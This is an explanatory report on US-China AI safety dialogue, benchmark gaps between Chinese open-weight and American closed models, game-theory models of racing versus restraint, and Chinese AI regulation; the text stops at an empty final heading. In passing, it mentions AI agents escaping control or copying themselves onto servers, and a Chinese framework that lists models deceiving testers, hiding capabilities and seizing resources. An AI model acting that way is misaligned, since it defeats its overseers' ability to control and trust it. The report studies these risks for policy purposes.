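# US-China engagement on AI safety and organic transparency between rival AI powers

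## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each government wants to be ahead of the other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for serious incidents. Washington calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing calls it the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

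Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this, so the public evidence for it is Bessent's account. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding and a brief hug at a summit that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

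The question is whether two states can compete over a technology and still cooperate on the dangers they share. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists dangers including attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that get out of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it.

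A promise to guard against AI risks does little to reassure a rival who cannot tell whether it is being kept, so it matters how much the US and China know about each other's AI. Neither country has inspectors in the other's data centres, but each knows a good deal because companies publish papers, sell products and release models, and because people change jobs and talk. "Organic transparency" means knowledge that comes from ordinary activity like this rather than from an agreed inspection system.

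### Who builds frontier AI, and on what terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the list changes every few months. In the United States, the main builders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta and xAI close behind. In China, they include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM). All of these are companies or parts of companies, and government officials in either country may know less about a new model than the engineers who trained it.

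The US and China have somewhat different goals for AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued in the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026) that American laboratories focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a human can, while Chinese firms and officials care more about putting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. He called the Chinese side "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". R. David Edelman of MIT agreed that "race" is too simple a term, but he thought the idea was more deeply rooted in Chinese policy than in American policy, where it often serves to justify decisions after the fact.

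American and Chinese firms also tend to sell AI differently. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Most leading American firms keep their models closed, meaning that they sell access but keep the weights private. Many Chinese firms release models with open weights, which anyone with the hardware can run and study. Edelman compared a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. The comparison slightly overstates how much an open model reveals because, as Edelman noted, a developer can publish the weights and still withhold the training data.

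Distillation and export controls also come up in almost every argument between the countries. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains another model on the answers. Export controls are the US legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, though Washington has allowed some sales under licence, including Nvidia's H200 processors, according to VOA. People disagree about whether either issue should stand in the way of safety talks.

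Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official meetings between governments, and only these can commit a government to anything. Track 2 dialogues are unofficial meetings of private experts. Track 1.5 dialogues are also unofficial, but the experts are joined by officials attending in a personal capacity.

### How close the two sides are

Edelman put the American lead at three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks. Most of the tests that independent bodies ran in 2026 suggest a lead of four to eight months, but they do not all measure the same thing.

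The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest earlier date on which the record holder was not significantly better. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. This comparison is lenient, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of Epoch AI's statistical resamples. If it has to score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The lag is also between open and closed models, not between China and the United States. The two gaps overlap a good deal, since the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 (from Moonshot) and GLM-5.1 (from Z.ai) were among the strong open models of that spring, but Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and OpenAI has published the weights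 of a few of its models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only hacking skill and covers two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a harder exercise, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap had shrunk. AISI cares about the lag because it is time to prepare for open-weight models that can hack. Once a developer publishes such a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

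AISI's result covers only cyber skills, and its simulated networks had no active defenders. AISI also warned that it could not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed American models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate, from October, that the best open model by then, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills. The gap may have widened again, or the two results may differ only because Epoch AI and AISI use different tests.

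Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 trails the frontier depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek put the gap at about three to six months in a technical paper quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. AISI found V4-Pro comparable to a closed model five months older on short cyber tasks, but weaker than one seven months older on the simulated network. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4-Pro across five fields and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

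Part of the explanation is probably that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to public tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 91% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 95.5% for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, it scored 42%, against 78%. Some of that contrast, but probably not all of it, arises because the science questions have become too easy to separate the best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often rent open models from outside hosts, which may serve degraded copies. CAISI avoided this by running the weights on its own servers.

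In July 2026, Moonshot presented Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, a public ranking, at 40% lower cost, and that American policymakers had until then taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lead. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) likewise described Chinese models as catching up with their American rivals. The Axios headline overstates the result, because Arena measures which answers users prefer rather than what a model can do on hard technical work, and Anthropic had already replaced Opus 4.8 as its flagship in June.

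These figures measure the lag only between models that developers have released. Epoch AI says that leading closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable systems for safety or commercial reasons, and a Chinese laboratory could do the same.

### Four ways to find out about a stronger model

Suppose a Chinese laboratory finishes training a model much stronger than any it has shown before, and for now keeps it on its own servers. How might the US government learn about it?

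A Chinese official might say so at a session of the AI dialogue, or a Chinese scientist might hint at it in a Track 2 meeting. Both are forms of dialogue, which has the great advantage that the listener can ask what the model is for, how the laboratory tested it, and what worried the testers. But the speaker may not know, may be less than fully truthful, and has no duty to raise the subject. Before the November summit, Bessent hoped for this kind of dialogue, with the two sides exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release. The understanding on military AI is also dialogue, because it rests on what two leaders told each other.

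A government might instead receive a notice, because the two had agreed in advance to inform each other whenever a laboratory, say, trains a model above a certain size or loses control of an agent. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a modest step that lowers the risk of misreading the other side without limiting anyone's capabilities. Because the trigger is agreed beforehand, a missing notice is also informative, since it means that either nothing has happened or the other side has broken its word. The planned incident channel could grow into something like this. Berkowitz noted that it is unclear for now which incidents would qualify and what the two sides would have to tell each other, and a powerful new model that causes no problems might not count as an incident under any definition.

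The news might also come from the laboratory's own business, when it publishes a paper or puts a product on sale. This is organic transparency, and it is how Washington learned most of the test results on the previous pages. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, and ran its own tests, none of which required an agreement with Beijing. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between two recent Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the model scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private programming test.

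The weakness of organic transparency is that Washington has to wait until the laboratory chooses to publish, and in the example there is nothing yet to download. Washington can infer very little from the laboratory's silence, because nobody has promised to disclose anything. Even once the weights are published, testers can find out what the model does, but not what else the laboratory has or who is already using it.

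In the fourth route, formal verification, one state uses agreed procedures, such as visits to data centres or chips that record how operators use them, to check whether another is complying with a commitment. (In computer science, the same term means a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires.) This is the only one of the four routes that might uncover the hidden model without relying on Chinese candour or the laboratory's decision to publish. It is also by far the hardest to get. An inspector who sees enough to confirm compliance may also see trade secrets or military weaknesses, a problem known as the transparency-security tradeoff. There must also be a commitment to inspect, and Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

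### The label and its hard case

"Organic transparency" is a descriptive label that seems to have no settled definition in published work and no clear originator. The nearest recent idea comes from Chan, who described on the Brookings podcast an exchange between the two countries' AI industries that continues almost against their governments' wishes. American developers like Chinese open models because they are cheap and easy to adapt, and many Chinese developers love Anthropic's Claude. But Chan was concerned about dependence and the damage a crude separation might do, and did not ask what either government learns from the exchange.

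Organic transparency resembles an older concept from arms control, national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection for observing another state from outside. Neither requires the other side to grant access. But states build national technical means in order to watch each other, whereas most organic transparency is a by-product of people doing business or science. Some cases have features of both, such as when a private analyst buys a satellite picture of a new data centre and posts it.

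Espionage is hard to classify. If an engineer at the Chinese laboratory passes its internal test results to a journalist, that is a leak, and leaks count as organic transparency. If the engineer instead passes the same file to an American intelligence officer who recruited him, Washington learns the same thing, also without any agreement, and rival powers spy on each other so routinely that it could be called ordinary activity. But the target of spying treats it as an attack and may respond by locking down its laboratories, which cuts off the papers and conversations that informed everyone else. The subject is already sensitive in Washington. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) was testimony at a congressional hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

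Distillation is a similar borderline case. A Chinese developer who asks an American model questions, as any customer might, learns something about the model. Asking millions of questions in order to copy the model is different, but it is hard to say how many questions it takes to cross that line. Espionage is also hard to count because the successful cases stay secret, so an outsider cannot tell how much the two governments know about each other.

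## Why would two rivals cooperate on AI risk?

Knowing more about a rival's AI does not by itself give a government a reason to cooperate. The usual argument for cooperation between the United States and China is that some harms from AI cross borders, that one country's precautions do not protect it from an accident in the other, and that limited cooperation can have drawbacks smaller than the harm it prevents. These premises hold better for some dangers than for others.

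### Dangers that cross borders

Loss of control fits the argument for cooperation best when it is severe. If an AI agent deletes a company's files, the damage may be confined to that company. An agent that copied itself onto servers around the world would be a problem for every country, whoever built it. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) treat the loss of control over superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all mental work) as a public cost, which falls on the developer and its rival alike. However careful an American laboratory is, it cannot stop a careless Chinese one from losing control of its AI, and the same is true in reverse.

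It is less clear whether rivals could cooperate without giving up much competitive advantage. Explaining how to test whether a model evades oversight probably does little to help a competitor. But a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, and perhaps a better weapon, so a laboratory that shares the method helps its competitor.

Both governments also have reason to fear terrorists and criminals who use AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays that differ on where the main danger lies. In one, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let nuclear powers attack each other safely. He worries more that individuals and small groups will gain the means to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons.

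An engineered germ would spread across borders, though a chemical attack would mostly harm the city where it happened. Safeguards on American models do not stop an attacker who uses a Chinese one. Still, each country can partly protect itself by stocking vaccines and patching software, whatever the other does. Cooperating against such attackers looks fairly easy on biological weapons, which neither government wants them to have. It is more awkward on hacking, because the two states hack each other and neither will want to reveal which weaknesses it knows about.

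Accidental military escalation involves both countries, and a malfunction on one side is enough to start it. Each can keep humans in charge of its own weapons but not of the other's. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) predicts that competition will push commanders to hand decisions to machines, and cites drones that Russia and Ukraine already use to find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. A promise of human control, like the one Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, is easy to make but may be harder to keep, since an army that waits for a human may react too slowly.

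Mistaken beliefs can also start a war. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that a leader who thinks a rival will soon be able to destroy his nuclear forces may attack first, even if no AI could make that possible. Talking might reduce this risk even if neither side gives up any capability.

### A worked example

A shared danger does not guarantee cooperation, because each side may prefer to let the other be careful. In a simple model, two states, A and B, each decide whether to race ahead with AI or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's listed first in each pair.

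| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 4 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. So A races whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same for the same reason. Both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by restraining, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Trust would not help, because A would race even if it were certain that B would restrain.

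Now suppose that racing alone carries enough danger of an accident to cut its payoff from 5 to 3. If A is sure that B will restrain, A prefers to restrain too, since 4 is more than 3. If A is sure that B will race, it still prefers to race. In between, the choice depends on p, the probability A gives to B's restraint. Restraining is worth 4p on average, because A gets nothing when B races, while racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p). Restraint is at least as good when

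4p ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), or p ≥ 2/3.

If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will hold back, restraint is worth 2 to A and racing 2.5, so A races. At 80%, restraint is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A holds back. This is called a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt. It has two stable outcomes, joint restraint and joint racing. Two states that both prefer restraint can still end up racing because each doubts the other.

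The example keeps the payoff for joint racing at 2, although accidents would presumably lower it too. If it drops to 1, A needs to think B is only 50% likely to restrain itself. Beliefs about the rival therefore matter a lot in a trust dilemma. However, Roussel and colleagues note that in one earlier model, knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely.

### Which game are they in?

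Much of the disagreement about cooperation is about the payoffs each state faces. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone loses security immediately, while the danger from badly controlled AI comes later. But this measure of security leaves out accidents, so the model largely assumes its conclusion that each state does better by racing.

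The payoffs could also be worse for cooperation than in a prisoner's dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two reckless players earn 2 each per round, while two careful players earn only 1. Such a game is called Deadlock, because both players prefer joint recklessness to joint restraint. However, the risk of disaster from recklessness builds up over the whole game. Two careful players expect a total of 59 each, while two reckless players expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Joint caution therefore has the higher expected payoff once the risk of disaster exceeds about 13%.

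Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, get a similar result from a model in which the players can change speed at any time. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits, and the risk grows the further ahead that firm gets. In the main equilibria they study, only racing is stable when risk is low, and racing is ruled out when risk is high. At intermediate risk, both racing and "pacing" are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, as in the trust dilemma.

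Fudenberg and Koh's model is about firms, but they think its results might also apply to the United States and China. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that has gone far enough beyond safety research stops and waits until either safety research or its rival catches up. It would be hard to persuade Washington to accept such a pause. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as AI development.

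The game may also differ by issue. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. This is a design choice rather than a finding, but it seems plausible. Two governments could compete without restraint over chips yet both be willing to test whether their models can help people build biological weapons, if each expects the other to do so.

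### The trust dilemma argument

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It grants two assumptions made by advocates of racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. It then argues that if these assumptions hold, racing is extremely dangerous even for the side that is ahead.

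A state that saw its rival about to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres while it still could. It might instead steal the rival's research and keep pace, leaving the rival with no lasting lead. Superintelligence would also be hard to control. It gives a decisive advantage only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and at that speed developers have little time to work out how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could dominate their own country as well as foreign ones. This would defeat the aim of Americans who want to win the race in order to protect democracy.

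Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would rather nobody built superintelligence, and that each would build it only for fear that the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table seems to swap the other two payoffs, but their text implies that a state gets 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. With these payoffs, the calculation above implies that a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing so is more than one-ninth, or about 11%. This is why they say that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect.

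But they also describe a case in which racing is rational. In this case, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and is 90% confident of controlling it. If it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China goes ahead, which the United States considers no better than losing control of its own system. Racing therefore carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome, compared with 20% for restraint, so the United States races. Restraint would be the better choice only if the United States were at least 90% sure that China would hold back too.

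Thresholds of 11% and 90% require very different amounts of trust, and they differ only because the payoffs do. Katzke and Futerman would reply that the second case ignores the risks of war and domestic upheaval. If these risks cut the chance that racing ends well from 90% to, say, 60%, the United States should hold back once it is 60% sure that China will too. Their argument weakens the case for racing, but a government that fears defeat as much as disaster would still want fairly good evidence that its rival will hold back.

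### The case for racing

People who favour racing usually think a lead would be decisive and lasting. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that the military advantage from superintelligence might be "comparable only with nuclear weapons". They also quote Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve military superiority. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, which suggests that someone can want the lead and still think the pace is too fast.

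In the worked example, a permanent lead might make racing alone worth 10 even after subtracting the danger of an accident. Racing would then beat joint restraint again, even if the rivals trusted each other completely. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth seems to see military AI roughly this way. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals don't quite match those of its users.

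Roussel and colleagues try to work out when such reasoning is correct. In their model, two states either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how uncertain both states are about what it takes to build superintelligence. If the catastrophe is bad enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. If it is somewhat less bad, they face a trust dilemma. In another case, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. If both fear losing more than they fear catastrophe, both race.

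The last of these outcomes is most likely when the two rivals are nearly level and the winner gains a lot. Most tests put American and Chinese models four to eight months apart. If that counts as nearly level, restraint is less likely. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Yet even Roussel and colleagues say there currently looks to be limited room for a moratorium. They expect that room to grow as more people come to fear losing control of AI.

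Sarah Kreps makes a different case for speed in her essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before artificial general intelligence arrives, when states have to guess what their rivals can do. A faster and more open race might shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is itself the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety. A fast race may also give competitors more reason to keep secrets, so it would not be the open race Kreps has in mind.

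### Is there a race at all?

All these models assume there is something to win. The law professors Arbel and Tokson doubt it. The space race had a clear end when astronauts reached the Moon, but military AI will keep improving with no final stage. A state could make a temporary lead permanent only by conquering its rival, crippling it or threatening it with destruction, and few politicians who talk about winning say they intend to do any of these.

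Leads in AI also tend to be short because knowledge leaks. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and revealed little about how it worked. But the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and four months later DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rival too. In the worked example, restraining alone does less harm when knowledge leaks, because the state that held back can catch up later. If the payoff for restraining alone rises from 0 to 1 while the payoff for racing alone stays at 3, the confidence a state needs in its rival falls from two-thirds to one-half.

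Arbel and Tokson note that a few producers have stayed ahead for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. They think AI is different because it depends less on factories and manufacturing experience, though it does depend on those chips. They also doubt that AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a permanent one, because returns usually diminish and hardware and electricity would still limit growth. A government that disagrees with this forecast has a reason to race.

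Other writers think there are several races. In their collection, Kreps and colleagues cite an article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five between the United States and China alone. That fits Chan's view that American laboratories and Chinese firms are largely pursuing different goals. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can create one, since each side's investment looks like a threat to the other and prompts it to invest more. If so, the number a government puts in the table for its rival's restraint depends partly on how that government itself talks about a race.

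### The nuclear precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear safety while each had thousands of warheads ready to use against the other. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) cites this as evidence that rivals can work together even on the technology at the centre of their rivalry. It relies on *Keep your enemies safer*, a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper.

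The best-known case of rivals sharing safety technology is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone without its code from arming a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s American officials explained the idea publicly, partly so that the Soviets would adopt it, but kept the detailed engineering and the weapon designs secret. Ding argues that how much rivals can share depends on the technology. An official can describe a simple lock in a speech, but more complex safety systems require engineers from both sides to work closely together, which takes trust and may expose details of the weapons.

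The United States did not need to trust the Soviet Union to share the idea of a lock that prevents unauthorised nuclear launches. If the Soviets used it, Americans were safer, and if they ignored it, the United States had lost almost nothing. Some AI safety knowledge may also carry little risk to share, such as a warning that a common type of agent fails in a particular way. But many methods for controlling AI also make it more useful, whereas a lock makes a bomb safer without making it more powerful.

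Nuclear weapons were also easier to distinguish from civilian technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, point out that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe, while civilian and military AI are often the same technology. Governments also controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most frontier AI.

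The United States has also cooperated with China on nuclear matters. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026), Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, recalls that China was a latecomer eager to learn while the United States led in every part of the field. In AI the two countries are only months apart, so the leader risks more by teaching the other.

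Cooperation also does not last by itself. Ten years ago the two countries jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear threats, their rivalry has since derailed official engagement on nuclear security. American and Chinese experts still met at the centre in July 2026, but unofficially.

### Promising topics for talks

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which American and Chinese documents already agree. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, technical standards, company white papers and reports on new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and marked 430 passages by the risk or type of regulation each discussed. Two authors then independently judged how far the countries agreed on each topic and settled their differences by discussion.

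| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users know too little about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Testing models, including by simulated attack; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
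| Weak | Loss of privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement is mostly on ordinary product safety. Loss of control and help with weapons both fall under dangerous capabilities, where the overlap is only moderate. Within that category, agreement is fairly strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and weaker on models that copy themselves or escape human control. Agreement on a topic can also hide differences in what people mean by it. Both countries want developers to test models, but Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content, and American tests more on capabilities that threaten national security.

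Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for such capabilities and ways to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. Both countries worry about the theft of model weights, and skilled hackers who work for no government threaten both. Siddiqui and colleagues would leave reliability and other commercial safety questions to standards bodies, and watermarks to industry groups. They suggest that Track 2 dialogues discuss newer ideas, such as registering models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or using AI to test other AI.

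These recommendations rest on documents that are now more than two years old. Most of the American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump has since rescinded. The paper also warns that the topics on which two countries agree are not necessarily the ones they most need to discuss. Cooperation may even be more valuable where they disagree, if one has overlooked a danger the other has seen.

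## Do Beijing and Washington take the same risks seriously?

Since Siddiqui and colleagues collected their documents, Xi has begun to speak publicly about losing control of AI. The Trump administration, which resists most limits on AI companies, now wants to discuss rogue AI agents with Beijing. The two governments name several of the same dangers, but they disagree about which matter most and what a government should regulate.

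### What Xi said about losing control

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the first he had attended in person. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, annotates the full official English translation. Much of the speech was a pitch to developing countries, with offers of training and a new Shanghai-based body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi also called for early warning and emergency response systems, and said AI must always stay under human control. Near the end he said that, with AI advancing so fast, governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan also translates this line more literally, as saying that the faster AI develops, the more promptly those measures must improve.

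Xi had raised related concerns before the warning. In 2025, he called for AI laws and risk monitoring at a Politburo study session, according to a state media summary translated in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In January 2026, he raised loss of control while discussing future technologies in general, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on the Shanghai conference. She knows of no earlier speech in which he applied the phrase specifically to AI.

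It is less clear what he meant by "controllable". Sheehan notes that Chinese officials have used the word for state control over the technology, human control over AI, and the safe running of industrial machinery. China's first technical document on emergencies involving generative AI dealt mainly with harmful content. Critics suspect that the Communist Party mostly fears losing control of information. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central, and that parts of its idea of safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

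The critics can point to Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security. In September 2026 he listed six main AI risks and put regime security first, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026), a Bulgarian article based on Newsweek reporting. Chen feared that hostile forces would use models outside Chinese control to spread messages that threaten China's "political security".

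Nathan Labenz, an American podcaster who spent two weeks in China in July, replies in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) that this reading is incomplete rather than wrong. The best evidence for his view is probably the new version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September. It lists risks that a government concerned only with censorship would have little reason to include, such as models that acquire permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, and hide what they can do.

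But officials can list a danger and still rank it low. An earlier issue of the newsletter AI Safety in China describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that rated loss of control over AGI a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that before Anthropic's Mythos Preview appeared in April, Beijing had raised AI safety as an issue but hadn't made up its mind. Arcesati doubts that Xi's July speech settles the matter. Still, Sheehan points out that people throughout the Chinese system quote Xi in regulatory fights and grant applications, so the speech should help those already working on loss of control.

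Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change of tone to the progress of Chinese models. While those models lagged, officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. Now that the models are near the frontier, the problem is more immediate, and China also needs foreign customers and governments to see it as responsible. Lu leaves open how far the shift is opportunistic.

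### How China approves an AI service

The Chinese government regulates AI far more actively than the American government does. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China. Before a company can offer a chatbot to the public, the service must pass a provincial review and then a national one, after which it joins a registry of approved services. Labenz says companies deal with the regulator weekly and sometimes daily. For about six months in 2023, the regulator kept Chinese firms from launching competitors to ChatGPT while officials wrote the standards. That delay counts against the view of some Americans that China would never slow its own companies down.

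Other rules cover recommendation algorithms, the labelling of AI-generated content, and AI companions (discussed in AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). A draft law on cybercrime would require monitoring for the mass production of malicious code.

However, most of these rules cover what a product does to its users. SemiAnalysis, a research firm cited in The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, says no binding Chinese rule requires developers to assess or publish risks once a model reaches a certain level of capability. The September framework describes such risks but does not require developers to assess or publish them. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains, when discussing an earlier version of the framework, that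 the regulator became cautious about binding laws after its rules on generative AI and relied on yearly updates to the framework instead.

China also lacked a close equivalent of the American and British institutes that test frontier models. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions, as its counterpart. That June, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not seem set up to test frontier models independently.

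### Should a government regulate the service or the model?

Suppose a company in Shanghai builds a chatbot on an open-weight model. The regulator reviews the chatbot, and the company adds a monitor that cuts off dangerous conversations. Someone in another country downloads the same weights and runs them without the monitor. Chinese rules deal mainly with the chatbot, while the American safety debate is about what that person could do with the weights.

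The Chinese approach of regulating apps makes practical sense. The largest models have around a trillion parameters, so a person in a mental health crisis will use one through a company's app rather than run it on a laptop. Labenz thinks American discussions pass over this too quickly.

The argument is much weaker for biological weapons. A small group with money and some expertise could rent the necessary hardware, and a single success would be enough to cause a disaster. Labenz found that Chinese officials and researchers were comfortable with open weights partly because they think China could withdraw a dangerous model at home. The state can put pressure on cloud providers, have the model delisted and perhaps find an unregistered operator by its electricity use. But no other government has that much control over its internet, and a germ made abroad with a Chinese model could still reach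 China.

American worries about open weights are also partly about where the models come from. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems and calls Chinese advanced AI a serious and growing threat to US national security. An official in Beijing could reasonably take that as an objection to Chinese success, even where the danger is real.

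Beijing may be moving a little towards American concerns. After Xi's speech, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what companies may release. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reported new Chinese export controls on AI, though its headline said they were "not the end of open weight". Xi had encouraged open source in July. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer says only a major security incident is likely to change Beijing's mind about open weights. China has a lot to lose by restricting them, since about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face now build on Chinese ones.

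### Research, disclosure and the Seoul commitments

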